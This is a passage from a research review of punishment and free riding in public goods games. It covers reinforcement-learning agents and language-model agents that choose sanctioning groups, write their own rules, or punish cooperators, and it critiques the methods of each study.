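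The result could also depend on chance. With a fine of 1 and a punishment cost of 0.525, an agent surrounded by four cooperators gains 0.4 by defecting but expects to lose 0.8 in fines. An agent surrounded by four defectors loses 0.4 by cooperating and expects to lose another 0.42 by punishing them. Either majority can therefore sustain itself, and some simulations ended in nearly full cooperation while others ended in nearly full defection. When Zhao and colleagues raised the cost step by step and then lowered it again, cooperation followed a different path as it recovered than it had as it collapsed. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), which studies punishment in public goods games on a grid, also notes that reinforcement learning reveals a dependence on history that evolutionary rules do not capture.

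### Learned and imposed punishment

These studies all report on whether cooperation lasts under punishment, but they differ in what the agents were free to learn.

| Study | What determines punishment | Effect on the punisher's payoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, reward of 12 | Learned | Gains 2 for each defector | Cooperation |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, reward of 7 | Learned | Loses 3 for each defector | No punishment, general defection |
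| Dong and colleagues, single round | Learned | Loses more as free riding grows | No lasting cooperation |
| Dong and colleagues, with homophily | Learned, with pressure to follow the majority | Same loss | Cooperation from some starting points |
| Tang and colleagues | Imposed on all agents by a formula | Loses points | Cooperation if the fine is high enough |
| Zhao and colleagues | Imposed on cooperators at a fixed rate | Loses points | Cooperation or collapse |

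When agents are made to punish, stable cooperation shows that they have no reason to stop contributing as long as the others keep punishing, but not that the others would keep punishing if they could stop. In Tang and colleagues' public goods game with a fine of 0.7, a single punisher is enough to make free riding unprofitable. An agent that contributed but never punished would avoid the cost of punishing while the others deterred free riding. Other agents would gain by doing the same, until no punishers were left. Tang and colleagues had their agents play against ordinary learners, but they measured how punishment changed in response, not which kind of agent earned more.

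The failures of learned punishment are not conclusive either. An agent may fail to punish because punishing leaves it worse off, or because it never discovers that punishing would benefit it. The agents with a reward of 7 had almost no way to gain from punishing, whereas those trained by RL Punish had a strong incentive to punish but did not learn to.

Being able to punish others at little loss to oneself is not enough on its own to produce high cooperation. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, let agents in a version of Cleanup give up 4 points to take 40 from another agent, a much better ratio than in most experiments with people. The agents also had a built-in motive to avoid cleaning less than the group's average, which could take effect only when they could identify each other. Groups with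 identifiable members took turns at cleaning and contributed significantly more than anonymous groups with the same means of punishment.

More recent training methods remove part of the conflict of interest. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to work in teams whose members were all credited with the team's total reward. After this training, cooperation did not improve uniformly in their tests of collective action, and it varied with enforcement and with the incentives in each situation.

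## Language-model agents choosing whether to join and fund a sanctioning system

The reinforcement-learning agents played under a punishment system that researchers had set up. Researchers have since let language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In one study, the models also wrote the group's rules. The most cooperative models nearly always joined the group with sanctions, but they rewarded each other far more than they punished. Agents that wrote their own rules never required one another to pay for punishment.

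### People who could choose their group

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach designed an experiment that gave people this choice. In every round of a public goods game, participants picked one of two groups. Only one group allowed its members to pay to punish or reward each other after seeing everyone's contributions.

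In the human benchmark used in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), participants increasingly moved to the group with sanctions, even those who had first preferred to do without them. By the end, 92.9 per cent had joined it. Participants contributed an average of 18.3 tokens out of 20 and punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave.

Unlike in pool punishment, a member of such a group can contribute to the project and benefit from others' enforcement without spending any tokens on sanctions. A player's choice of group therefore shows whether it wants enforcement, but its willingness to pay for enforcement has to be measured by its spending on sanctions.

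### The same choice for language models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave this choice to sets of seven agents, all running on the same language model, for 15 rounds. Each agent first chose a group and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them among that group's members only. Every agent then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave the target one token if it was a reward, or took away three if it was a punishment.

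Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if all seven contribute everything and nobody sanctions anyone, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. A contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent who gave it, so a free rider gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. Six punishment tokens, one from each of the other members, are enough to cancel that gain.

The agents saw their own last five rounds and anonymous data on everyone else. Their labels changed every round, and they could not talk to each other. By design, the prompt gave them no goal, such as earning as much as possible.

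Four of the models were ordinary language models. The other three were OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, which are reasoning models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Average contribution | Joined sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
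|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
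| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns. The four ordinary models became increasingly cooperative. The o1-mini agents left the sanctioning group and eventually contributed nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly changed its behaviour and kept contributing about half its tokens. O1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and defection. There is very little evidence for this last pattern, because these two expensive models played only one game each, while the others played five.

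The comparison also slightly favors the human participants, because their share in the sanctioning group comes from the final rounds, after they had had time to move, whereas the models' figures are averages over the whole game.

### Rewards instead of punishment

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, unlike the human participants. The published ratios leave out how many tokens the agents spent, but the payoffs make it possible to work out the amount that went on punishment. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so it leaves the average payoff unchanged. A token spent on punishment removes four tokens from the game. If agents contribute $\bar{c}$ tokens on average and spend $\bar{p}$ on punishment, their average payoff is

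$$40 + 0.6\,\bar{c} - 4\,\bar{p}$$

By this calculation, GPT-4o's agents spent almost nothing on punishment, which matches their ratio of zero. They also earned the most. Llama's agents each spent about one token per round on punishment. If the ratio counts tokens, they each spent between 15 and 20 per round on rewards, which was most of what they had.

At high effort, o3-mini spent about 2.6 tokens per agent on punishment. Its contributions should have raised the average payoff to 47.5, but the actual average was 37, less than if the agents had all kept their tokens and punished no one. This was overpunishment by the worked example's definition, though the result again comes from a single game.

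Rewards waste no tokens, but they are an awkward way to sustain cooperation. Suppose each of seven contributors gives three tokens to every other contributor. An agent that stops contributing loses 18 tokens in rewards, more than the 15.4 it gains by free riding, so it is better off contributing. But the seven agents have to transfer 126 tokens every round, and each ends up with the same 52 it would have had if all seven had contributed without rewards. An agent that contributes and collects rewards but gives none ends the round with 70.

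Agents are tempted to free ride on the rewarding in every round, however well everyone behaves, whereas with punishment a second-order free rider saves a token only when there is somebody to punish. Oliver's argument about the cost of rewards therefore applies to these agents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suspect that the preference for rewards could make cooperation less stable in the long run.

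It is unclear whether the sanctions kept Llama cooperating. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did one extra run in which a punishment token removed one token instead of three, and another in which it cost the punisher three tokens instead of one. Llama contributed 94 and 92 per cent of its endowment in these runs, compared with 94 per cent under the original rules. Llama may therefore cooperate without the threat of punishment, but the experiment had no condition in which every agent had to play without sanctions to test this.

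### First-order or second-order free riding?

The reasoning models failed mostly through first-order free riding. The o1-mini agents contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of decisions, and the o1-preview agents did so in 51 per cent. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in a group without enforcement.

An agent that stayed out of the sanctioning group avoided enforcement altogether, which left it in a group where nobody had a reason to contribute. This was not second-order free riding, because each group had its own project and the agent received nothing from the cooperation that the sanctioning group's members enforced.

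The reasons the agents gave fit this reading. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the explanations into 15 categories. When o1-mini chose a group, 37 per cent of its explanations mentioned avoiding risk, compared with 6 per cent among the cooperative models, and 27 per cent mentioned a wish to keep things simple, compared with less than 1 per cent. Free riding came up in 20 per cent. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, and GPT-4o may have sorted some explanations wrongly.

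The o1-mini agents were the most reluctant to join the sanctioning group and spent 28 per cent of their time there, but they seem to have paid their share of the punishment when they joined. Averaged over that time, their punishment comes to about three tokens per member per round, roughly three times as much as Llama's.

GPT-4o agents joined the sanctioning system and contributed, but left partial contributors unpunished. In not punishing, they behaved more like second-order free riders, although they all did this, so none of them benefited from others' punishing. Second-order free riding requires at least one member to spend on punishment while another doesn't, and the published averages don't show how spending varied within a group. A better test would mix models, for instance by placing a few o3-mini agents that punish among GPT-4o agents and comparing their earnings.

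### Is reasoning to blame?

Later work casts doubt on the suggestion in the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* that reasoning is to blame. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games that set individual against common interests. One was a three-player public goods game in which defecting gained a player half a point. Each game lasted a single round, and the prompt told the models to maximise their own points.

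Nearly all the models defected nearly all the time. Gemini 3 Flash gives the cleanest comparison, because Tewolde and colleagues ran it both with and without reasoning, and it defected either way. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it too free rode in around 80 per cent of cases in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that modern models defect even without reasoning because developers now train all of them on text produced by reasoning models.

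One-shot games show that a model can free ride without reasoning at length, but they can't establish whether these models would join or fund a sanctioning system.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, used a game much closer to the worked example, with four players, ten rounds and a punishment stage in which a player could spend one token to remove three from another. In one set of runs, the players were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, and the multiplier was 4. Cooperation rose from 0 per cent without messages to 100 per cent with non-binding messages. Madmoun and Lahlou present this as a result about advanced reasoning models, but only o1-preview is a reasoning model, and they report the results for all three models together.

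The game was also not a social dilemma, because with four players and a multiplier of 4, each contributed token returns one token to its contributor and gives one to each of the other players. Agents that kept their tokens deprived the others but gained nothing themselves, so they were not free riding for profit. Messages may well solve a problem like this, where players only need a reason to pick the better of two options, and still fail when contributing means a real loss.

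In Madmoun and Lahlou's other runs, with the usual multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the endowment, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They argue that payoffs fell because agents that announced their cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

Another possible explanation is that the games with messages had fewer rounds. At a multiplier of 4, full contribution for ten rounds should earn each player 800 tokens, but the reported payoff with messages is 480, exactly what six rounds would produce. If the games with messages were also shorter at the lower multiplier, the average payoff per round rose from about 18 tokens to 21. Until someone confirms the number of rounds, the contribution rates are safer evidence than the payoffs.

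Without messages, the ten-round payoff of 184.4 tokens was less than the 200 each player would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The agents contributed almost half their tokens, but punishing one another lost them more than those contributions gained.

GPT-4o behaved quite differently across the three studies. It contributed 13.7 tokens out of 20 when the prompt named no goal. When told to maximise its own score, it mostly free rode in Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game and, in another study, was among the models that never cooperated without messages. The games differ in other ways, but the instruction probably matters a good deal. If so, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models are more likely to adopt a selfish goal when given none. This claim is narrower than saying that reasoning destroys cooperation, and it fits the later results better.

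### Agreements that enforce themselves

Tewolde and colleagues also tried several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Their ranking of these methods shows how models respond when nobody has to volunteer to enforce an agreement, though none of the methods had individual players give up some of their own payoff to punish others. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

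| What the players could do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Play once, with nothing added | 0.07 |
| See partners' past moves and those of the partners' earlier partners | 0.23 |
| See partners' past moves only | 0.32 |
| Play repeatedly with the same partners | 0.59 |
| Hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan | 0.70 |
| Sign a contract with payments that depend on each player's move | 0.80 |

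The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. In the three-player public goods game, a contract could require anyone who defects to pay 0.3 points to each of the other two. A defector would then lose 0.6 points to gain 0.5. The payment is automatic, so no player can leave the sanctioning to others. The points also go to the other players, whereas punishment destroys them. Contracts therefore avoid the second-order problem, provided someone outside the game can force defectors to pay.

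Players had only reputation to rely on, so they had to sanction defectors themselves by refusing to cooperate with them, much as in Panchanathan and Boyd's model. A second-order free rider in this setting is a player who cooperates with everyone, including defectors. Giving players information about a partner's earlier partners lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.23, although it should have helped by letting them tell a justified refusal from a selfish one.

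The models defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners who had defected in the previous round, so they were not too lenient with defectors. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so an agent would gain little from a good reputation.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated populations in which better-scoring models became more common. Scores rose to 0.99 or more with repeated play, mediators or contracts, but cooperation fell even lower with none of them. They could not run this test for reputation.

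### When agents write their own rules

Language-model agents also request automatic enforcement, perhaps unsurprisingly if they do well under it. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote their own constitution, a list of rules that the program inserted into every agent's prompt. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which were decided by majority vote. The experiment was run ten times in each of three settings: a grid where agents gathered resources, a trading market, and a public goods game with punishment.

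The agents never adopted a rule telling members to pay to punish each other in any of the 30 runs. In 29 of them, they instead adopted administrative penalties, such as a reduced share for anyone who missed a contribution target. One constitution for the public goods game included a rule that shortfalls would be "automatically adjusted", but the program had no mechanism for adjusting them.

Niranjani and colleagues compared these constitutions with ones found by an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the rules and a program kept the versions that scored best. The search produced three rules for the public goods game:

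- contribute all ten tokens every round,
- spend one token on punishing anyone who contributed less in the previous round, up to one token a round,
- announce the intention to contribute fully.

They scored each run by

$$S = 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C$$

where $P$ measures how productive the group was, $V$ the share of agents that survived and $C$ conflict. The evolved rules scored 0.472, the agents' own constitutions 0.376, and games with no constitution 0.336. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the gap to punishment. Deliberating agents, they argue, are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members, while an outside search has no such scruples.

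Niranjani and colleagues' data don't support the claim about punishment. The appendix defines $C$ for the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, and it was zero in every run. The main text instead defines $C$ as free riding within teams. If the appendix is right, no agent paid to punish another, and the evolved constitution did better because its first rule told everyone to contribute everything. The search could have kept the punishment rule by accident, since a rule that nobody acts on doesn't affect the score. At most, the rule may have worked as a threat, which Niranjani and colleagues could check by deleting it and running the games again.

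The evolved rules were also inflexible. When Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that contributing destroyed tokens, the agents kept contributing as instructed. They scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for the deliberating groups and 0.513 for groups with no rules.

Second-order free riding may explain why the agents never proposed to punish each other. The game gave them a strong motive to leave punishment to others, because every ten rounds the program, acting as a central authority, eliminated the player with the least wealth. If one of six players free rides while the rest contribute, the free rider earns 22.5 tokens a round and each contributor earns 12.5, so the next player eliminated is a contributor. A contributor who has spent even one token more than the others on punishment is eliminated first.

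An agent that benefits when others fund punishment has reason to vote for a rule requiring them to, and then to ignore the rule itself. Heckathorn described this hypocrisy, but these agents showed no sign of it. So although failing to carry out such a rule is clearly second-order free riding, failing to propose one may not be.

The 29 constitutions with administrative penalties are consistent with a preference for central enforcement, which would also match participants' choice of pool punishment in Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski's experiment. However, those participants had to pay for their punishment fund, while the agents' imaginary enforcer was free, and anybody might prefer free enforcement. The agents would have shown a real preference for central enforcement if they had voted to tax themselves to fund it.

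The wording of the prompts could explain the result without either motive. The deliberation prompt asked the agents to review the rules, the results so far and the pattern of eliminations, but did not mention punishment. The evolutionary search prompt listed the punishment action and its cost. Only the ten public goods runs had a dedicated punishment action, although agents on the grid could attack and steal. A fairer comparison would describe the same actions in both prompts and let the deliberating agents choose between punishing others themselves and funding an enforcer that works.

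### Punishment when the payoffs are hidden

In all these games the prompt explains how each action affects payoffs, so a model may recognise a textbook problem and recall the textbook answer. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, leaves out that explanation. Its agents share a stock of fish that grows back more slowly when it is depleted. Each agent decides how hard to fish and has to learn the consequences from experience.

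After each catch an agent can punish another at a cost to itself. Its wealth changes from one round to the next according to

$$P_i(t+1) = P_i(t) + h_i(t) - c - \gamma B_i(t) - \beta V_i(t)$$

where $h_i$ is its catch and $c$ the amount it must eat. $B_i$ is 1 if it punished someone and $V_i$ is 1 if someone punished it, so $\gamma$ is the cost of punishing and $\beta$ the penalty. The agents also propose a rule for the whole group and vote on the proposals. The program announces the winning rule, but the agents have to judge for themselves who has broken it and whether to do anything about it. The rule is collective, while its enforcement is left to individuals.

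Gupta and colleagues gave the agents either altruistic or selfish initial beliefs and measured how long the group lasted, up to 50 rounds, before the fish ran out or an agent starved. When fish were plentiful, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 outlasted all six other models and often reached the limit. This is further evidence that reasoning models can sustain cooperation, although survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation here because altruistic groups sometimes caught so little that a member starved.

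Voting on a rule helped groups last longer than learning from successful neighbours did. Groups that could do neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from their neighbours' results lasted 18 rounds, and those that could only vote lasted 27, or 38 if they had started out selfish. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish agents who watch each other imitate short-term winners, who in this game are those who overfish.

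The language-model experiments did not include the corresponding test for punishment. In a simulation with simple rule-following agents, the stock collapsed sooner when punishment was switched off in round 15. The language-model groups could punish throughout, but the published comparisons don't show how often they did. These groups may have lasted as long as they did because members paid to enforce the rule they had voted for, or because announcing a rule was enough.

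## Language-model agents in the human punishment experiment

Economists measure the effect of punishment on people by having fixed groups play the same game with and without it. The studies in which language models picked a group or wrote a constitution did not make this comparison, but two preprints from 2026 do. Both use the rules of the sixteen-city experiment. Punishment usually raised contributions or left them about the same in that experiment, but it often lowered them among language models.

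### Six sizes of the same model

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (0.5B to 32B), the adjustable numbers inside a model. Using one family kept differences between developers out of the comparison. Each group consisted of four copies of the same model playing ten rounds together. Each condition had 24 groups, the same number as the benchmark sample of students from St Gallen.

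The table gives the average contribution in the last round, out of 20 tokens.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 9.78 | 12.99 | 11.45 | 15.56 | 12.47 | 8.01 |
| With punishment | 9.53 | 10.79 | 9.12 | 13.59 | 10.29 | 7.50 |
| Change | −0.25 | −2.20 | −2.32 | −1.97 | −2.18 | −0.51 |

In the human results that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised the average contribution in the last round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. None of the models could have matched that rise of about 12 tokens, because they already contributed at least 8 without punishment. When nobody could punish, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, whereas the models' tended to stay flat or rise. There was therefore less free riding for punishment to prevent among the models, which would explain why they gained less than people did but would not explain a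 loss.

The agents may not have known that anyone could punish them. Teo states that an appendix contains every prompt they received. The contribution prompts in it describe the shared pot and the results of earlier rounds but do not mention punishment. If agents in the punishment condition got these same prompts, the threat of punishment could not have raised their contributions as it did in Zurich. They could at most have noticed that they had earned less than expected, so the experiment may have tested how models react to unexplained losses.

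Teo also checked whether the word for the sanction mattered. The table uses results from a version that called it a "deduction". In four of the six sizes, Teo also tried "fee", "points" and "punishment". Contributions were lower than without the sanction in 15 of the 16 combinations of size and word, so the direction of the result does not depend on one word. The exception was the 7B model with "fee", at 16.03 tokens. The size of the drop is much less certain. At 14B, the last-round average was 10.70 tokens with "punishment" and 5.92 with "points", a gap more than twice as large as the drop in the table.

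### Whom the models punished

To find out who received the punishment, Teo fitted a straight line

$$R_j = a + b\,c_j$$

where $c_j$ is what agent $j$ contributed and $R_j$ is how much punishment it received. The number $b$ is the targeting slope. It is negative if low contributors receive more punishment and positive if high contributors do.

| Model size | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, first round |
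|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5B | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3B | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7B | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14B | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32B | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished high contributors more than low contributors, while the 32B model punished low contributors more. The models of the two remaining sizes punished both groups almost equally.

If $R_j$ counts punishment points, the slope $b$ also shows whether contributing was worthwhile. An agent loses 0.6 tokens by contributing one more, and each punishment point removes three, so the extra token changes its payoff by $-0.6 - 3b$. Contributing raises the payoff only if $b$ is below −0.2. At 7B, an agent lost about 2.2 tokens for each extra token it contributed. At 32B it gained 0.15, so these agents targeted low contributors just enough to make contributing worthwhile, yet they still contributed slightly less than they did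 without punishment. Either they could not tell why their earnings had changed, or they hardly adjusted to events in the game. Teo favours the second explanation for the models' behaviour in general, since they also kept contributing as usual when the prompt announced the final round.

A positive slope can arise without antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues compared each target's contribution with the punisher's, while the slope compares targets' contributions with each other. An agent that gives 20 tokens and punishes someone who gave 14, but spares someone who gave 8, raises the slope without punishing antisocially. The slope can also be positive if the more generous groups punish more, even when every group directs its punishment at its lowest contributor. Teo reports no adjustment for this.

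Teo calls the antisocial punishment a reflex because it was already present in the first round, before any agent could have had a grievance. This holds for the 1.5B and 14B agents, whose first-round slopes exceed 1. But the 7B agents, which had the second-highest slope overall, had a first-round slope of −0.54, so they began by punishing low contributors and switched to high contributors later.

The punishment prompt shows an agent only what each member contributed in the current round, so the agents can't have changed their behavior because they remembered being punished. Given the same contributions in round one and round ten, the model would make the same choice, apart from some randomness. The slope must have changed because the contributions did, or by chance. Chance is a serious possibility, since each condition had only 96 agents in the first round and copies of one model tend to contribute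 similar amounts. A few unusual agents could then determine the slope, and Teo gives no margins of error.

Teo presents the targeting results as a secondary observation that needs replication, because the slope changed direction with model size and varied substantially with the wording. The program that converted the agents' written answers into numbers also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read an answer, so the recorded amounts of punishment are minimums. Teo expects this to have little effect on the slope, which is reasonable if the unreadable answers were spread at random, since they would then only pull the slope towards zero. If the models gave such answers more often in some situations than in others, the zeros could have distorted the slope as well.

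### Why these agents could not take revenge

Teo found almost no correlation between how much punishment an agent received in one round and how much it handed out in the next. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.12, which Teo takes as a sign that the models do not retaliate.

But the agents had no way to retaliate. Punishers were told in the prompt that their targets would not know who had punished them, so an agent could not take revenge on a particular punisher. Participants in the sixteen cities did not know who had punished them either, but they knew they had been punished and could punish the people they suspected. None of the prompts in Teo's appendix informs an agent that it has been punished. Even a model strongly disposed to retaliate would have produced a correlation near zero under these conditions.

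The agents could not feud because they did not know who had punished them. Each round also had only one punishment stage, so nobody could retaliate before the next round's contributions. The experiment does not show whether language models would start feuds if they knew who had punished them.

### Twelve models on one graphics card

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open models of up to 32 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card. The public goods game again used the worked example's rules. Adding punishment lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a statistical comparison, by as much as 10.6 tokens, or 0.53 of the endowment.

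Most of the models punished in nearly every game. The median model spent 2.5 tokens per agent per round on punishment, and each of those tokens removed three more from its target, so punishment reduced earnings by an average of 10 tokens per agent per round. Full cooperation adds only 12 tokens to what an agent would earn if nobody contributed. Agents in a group that punished this much would each have to contribute almost 17 tokens per round to earn as much as agents in a group that neither contributed nor punished. By the worked example's definition, this was overpunishment in any group whose contributions did not rise.

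Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of these agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people.

### Did punishment cause the fall?

Bin Tareaf ran the same game with each model, with and without the punishment option. For the four models whose contributions fell, this comparison is good evidence that the option lowered contributions. The correlation is weaker evidence about the punishment itself, because it compares models that differ in many other ways.

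Lower contributions may lead to more punishment, rather than the reverse, because when a model's agents contribute less, whatever the reason, there is more free riding to punish. Contributions could also fall further in some models than in others. Without punishment, agents running on Gemma 2 gave almost everything in the last round, while those on Qwen3-32B gave nothing.

The two models that never punished may have had nobody to punish. Without the punishment option, Qwen3-8B agents contributed their whole endowment and Qwen3-14B agents contributed half, with no variation. If they did the same when they could punish, all four members of each group gave equal amounts, which could explain why they didn't punish and why their contributions stayed the same. But if these two models' contributions also changed least, as seems likely, the correlation among the other nine models would still be about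 −0.7.

Another possibility is that the extra instructions disrupted some models' behavior. Small changes to a prompt had large effects throughout the study. When Bin Tareaf presented the same character description as a table instead of a sentence, Qwen2.5-7B's contributions rose by about four tokens. A model that reacts this strongly to formatting might punish freely and contribute less just because the prompt now describes punishment.

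An experiment could separate these explanations by letting agents punish but secretly discarding the punishments in half of the games. If contributions fell just as far in those games, losing tokens could not be the cause. A similar check changed the results in another part of Bin Tareaf's study, where groups of agents had to agree on a name. The agents seemed to agree at once without negotiating, but when Bin Tareaf shuffled the list of names for each agent, most models took noticeably longer.

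Bin Tareaf does not report which agents were punished. Contributions could have fallen because agents punished cooperators, as some of Teo's agents did, or because they punished everyone too much.

### Telling agents to punish more

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, came closer to testing cause and effect by changing how willing agents were to punish. They used a version of the Zurich game with four language models and added one sentence to the agents' prompts. One version of the sentence said that the agent was willing to spend to make a point, even at a cost to itself.

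That sentence raised the number of punishments from 6.7 to about 22 per game. The average contribution rose by 1.45 tokens even though the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything fell by 2.7 percentage points, so agents gave more on average when they did contribute. Cooperation therefore did not collapse when punishment tripled, although Bin Tareaf's correlation might suggest that it would. Both results can still be right, since the sentence may have changed the agents' attitude to contributing as well as to punishing.

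Without the added sentence, agents that had just received punishment contributed no more in the next round than those that had not. In Zurich, by contrast, most low contributors gave more after being punished. Liu and colleagues also found that 52 per cent of the agents' punishment fell on members who had contributed at least their group's average. Agents could reach this share without preferring to punish cooperators. In a group of three full contributors and one free rider, random punishment would fall on above-average contributors 75 per cent of the time.

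Liu and colleagues did not run the game without punishment, so they can't say whether the option to punish helped or harmed cooperation overall. The punishers were also anonymous in this study.

### What small models can tell us about larger ones

Small open models are useful for this research because anyone can rerun the experiments on the same models, and they are cheap enough for a researcher to run thousands of games in which only one thing changes. But the results are a poor guide to the most capable models available, because behaviour does not change steadily with size.

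The two preprints even report opposite trends for the same models. In Bin Tareaf's games without punishment, last-round contributions in the Qwen 2.5 family rose from 48 per cent of the endowment at 7B to 79 per cent at 14B. In Teo's, they fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The basic payoffs were identical, so the difference must come from the prompts, the software settings or chance. Because the trends conflict, nobody can extend either one to a model many times larger. Bin Tareaf says the study does not establish how frontier models behave.

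More capable models may also behave differently from these. Teo cites a benchmark by F. M. Affonso in which frontier models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end. An agent that thinks that far ahead would have no selfish reason to punish in that round either.

Some evidence comes from larger models, though not from a comparison with and without punishment. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave commercial models and large open ones a single chance to pay to punish someone who had failed to cooperate. OpenAI's GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials as an uninvolved observer, but in only 13 as the victim. The reasoning model o1 punished in 59 trials as an observer and 4 as the victim. The Gemini and DeepSeek models punished in at least 74 trials in each role.

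Large models will often pay to punish an obvious offender. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let GPT-4o choose a sanctioning system, it spent almost nothing on punishing partial contributors, which suggests that the clarity of the offence matters. Li and Shirado let victims punish only a partner who had given nothing, so their experiment did not test whether these models would punish cooperators. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

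A model that punishes the wrong agents in a public goods game may still be able to follow a rule about whom to punish. In the restaurant simulations by Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, Llama 3 70B reliably punished the right agents when its prompt specified which ones deserved it. In the standard experiment, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as an offence.

They also did not react to bad treatment as people typically do. In Bin Tareaf's games without punishment, first-round contributions matched the human average in eight of 11 models, but last-round contributions matched in none, mostly because the agents did not cut back as people do. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, found that supplying this reaction helps. They had a language model simulate 250 of the human games from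 Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, some of which allowed punishment, and scored how closely the groups' earnings matched the human results. A score of 0 meant the match was no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 meant it was as good as a second human sample. The model scored −1.0 on its own and 65.5 when each simulated player came with a record of how sharply a real participant had cut contributions after free riding or conflict. Na and colleagues do not report the games with punishment separately, so it is unclear whether the profiles improved the simulation of punishment itself.

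### When agents might know who punished them

Madmoun and Lahlou come closest to testing revenge. In their main experiment, each group contained four large open models: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-V3. The prompt included a history of all players' contributions and punishments. Agents may have been able to see who had punished them, depending on how the program laid out that history.

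Groups with no earlier training games earned 211.7 tokens per player over ten rounds. They would have earned 200 if nobody had contributed or punished, and 320 with full cooperation and no punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou print some of the agents' reasoning, including two passages that bear on retaliation. A Mixtral agent decided not to punish in the first round because punishment might start a cycle of retaliation. A Qwen agent kept all its tokens in the last round, and its reasoning mentioned that it had received heavy punishment despite contributing about as much as the others.

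The first agent chose not to punish, to avoid revenge, and the second withdrew its contribution instead of punishing anyone. People did both in Nikiforakis's experiments. But these are two examples chosen from many games, and Madmoun and Lahlou did not count how often punished agents punished back.

Nobody appears to have published such a count for language models that know who punished them. Nikiforakis's three-stage game would provide one if researchers ran it twice, naming the punishers in one version and telling agents only how much punishment they had received in the other. The difference would show how much naming the punishers adds to any general tendency to retaliate, and researchers could compare the result with the 25 to 30 per cent of punishments that people retaliated against.

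## Language-model agents that can report each other

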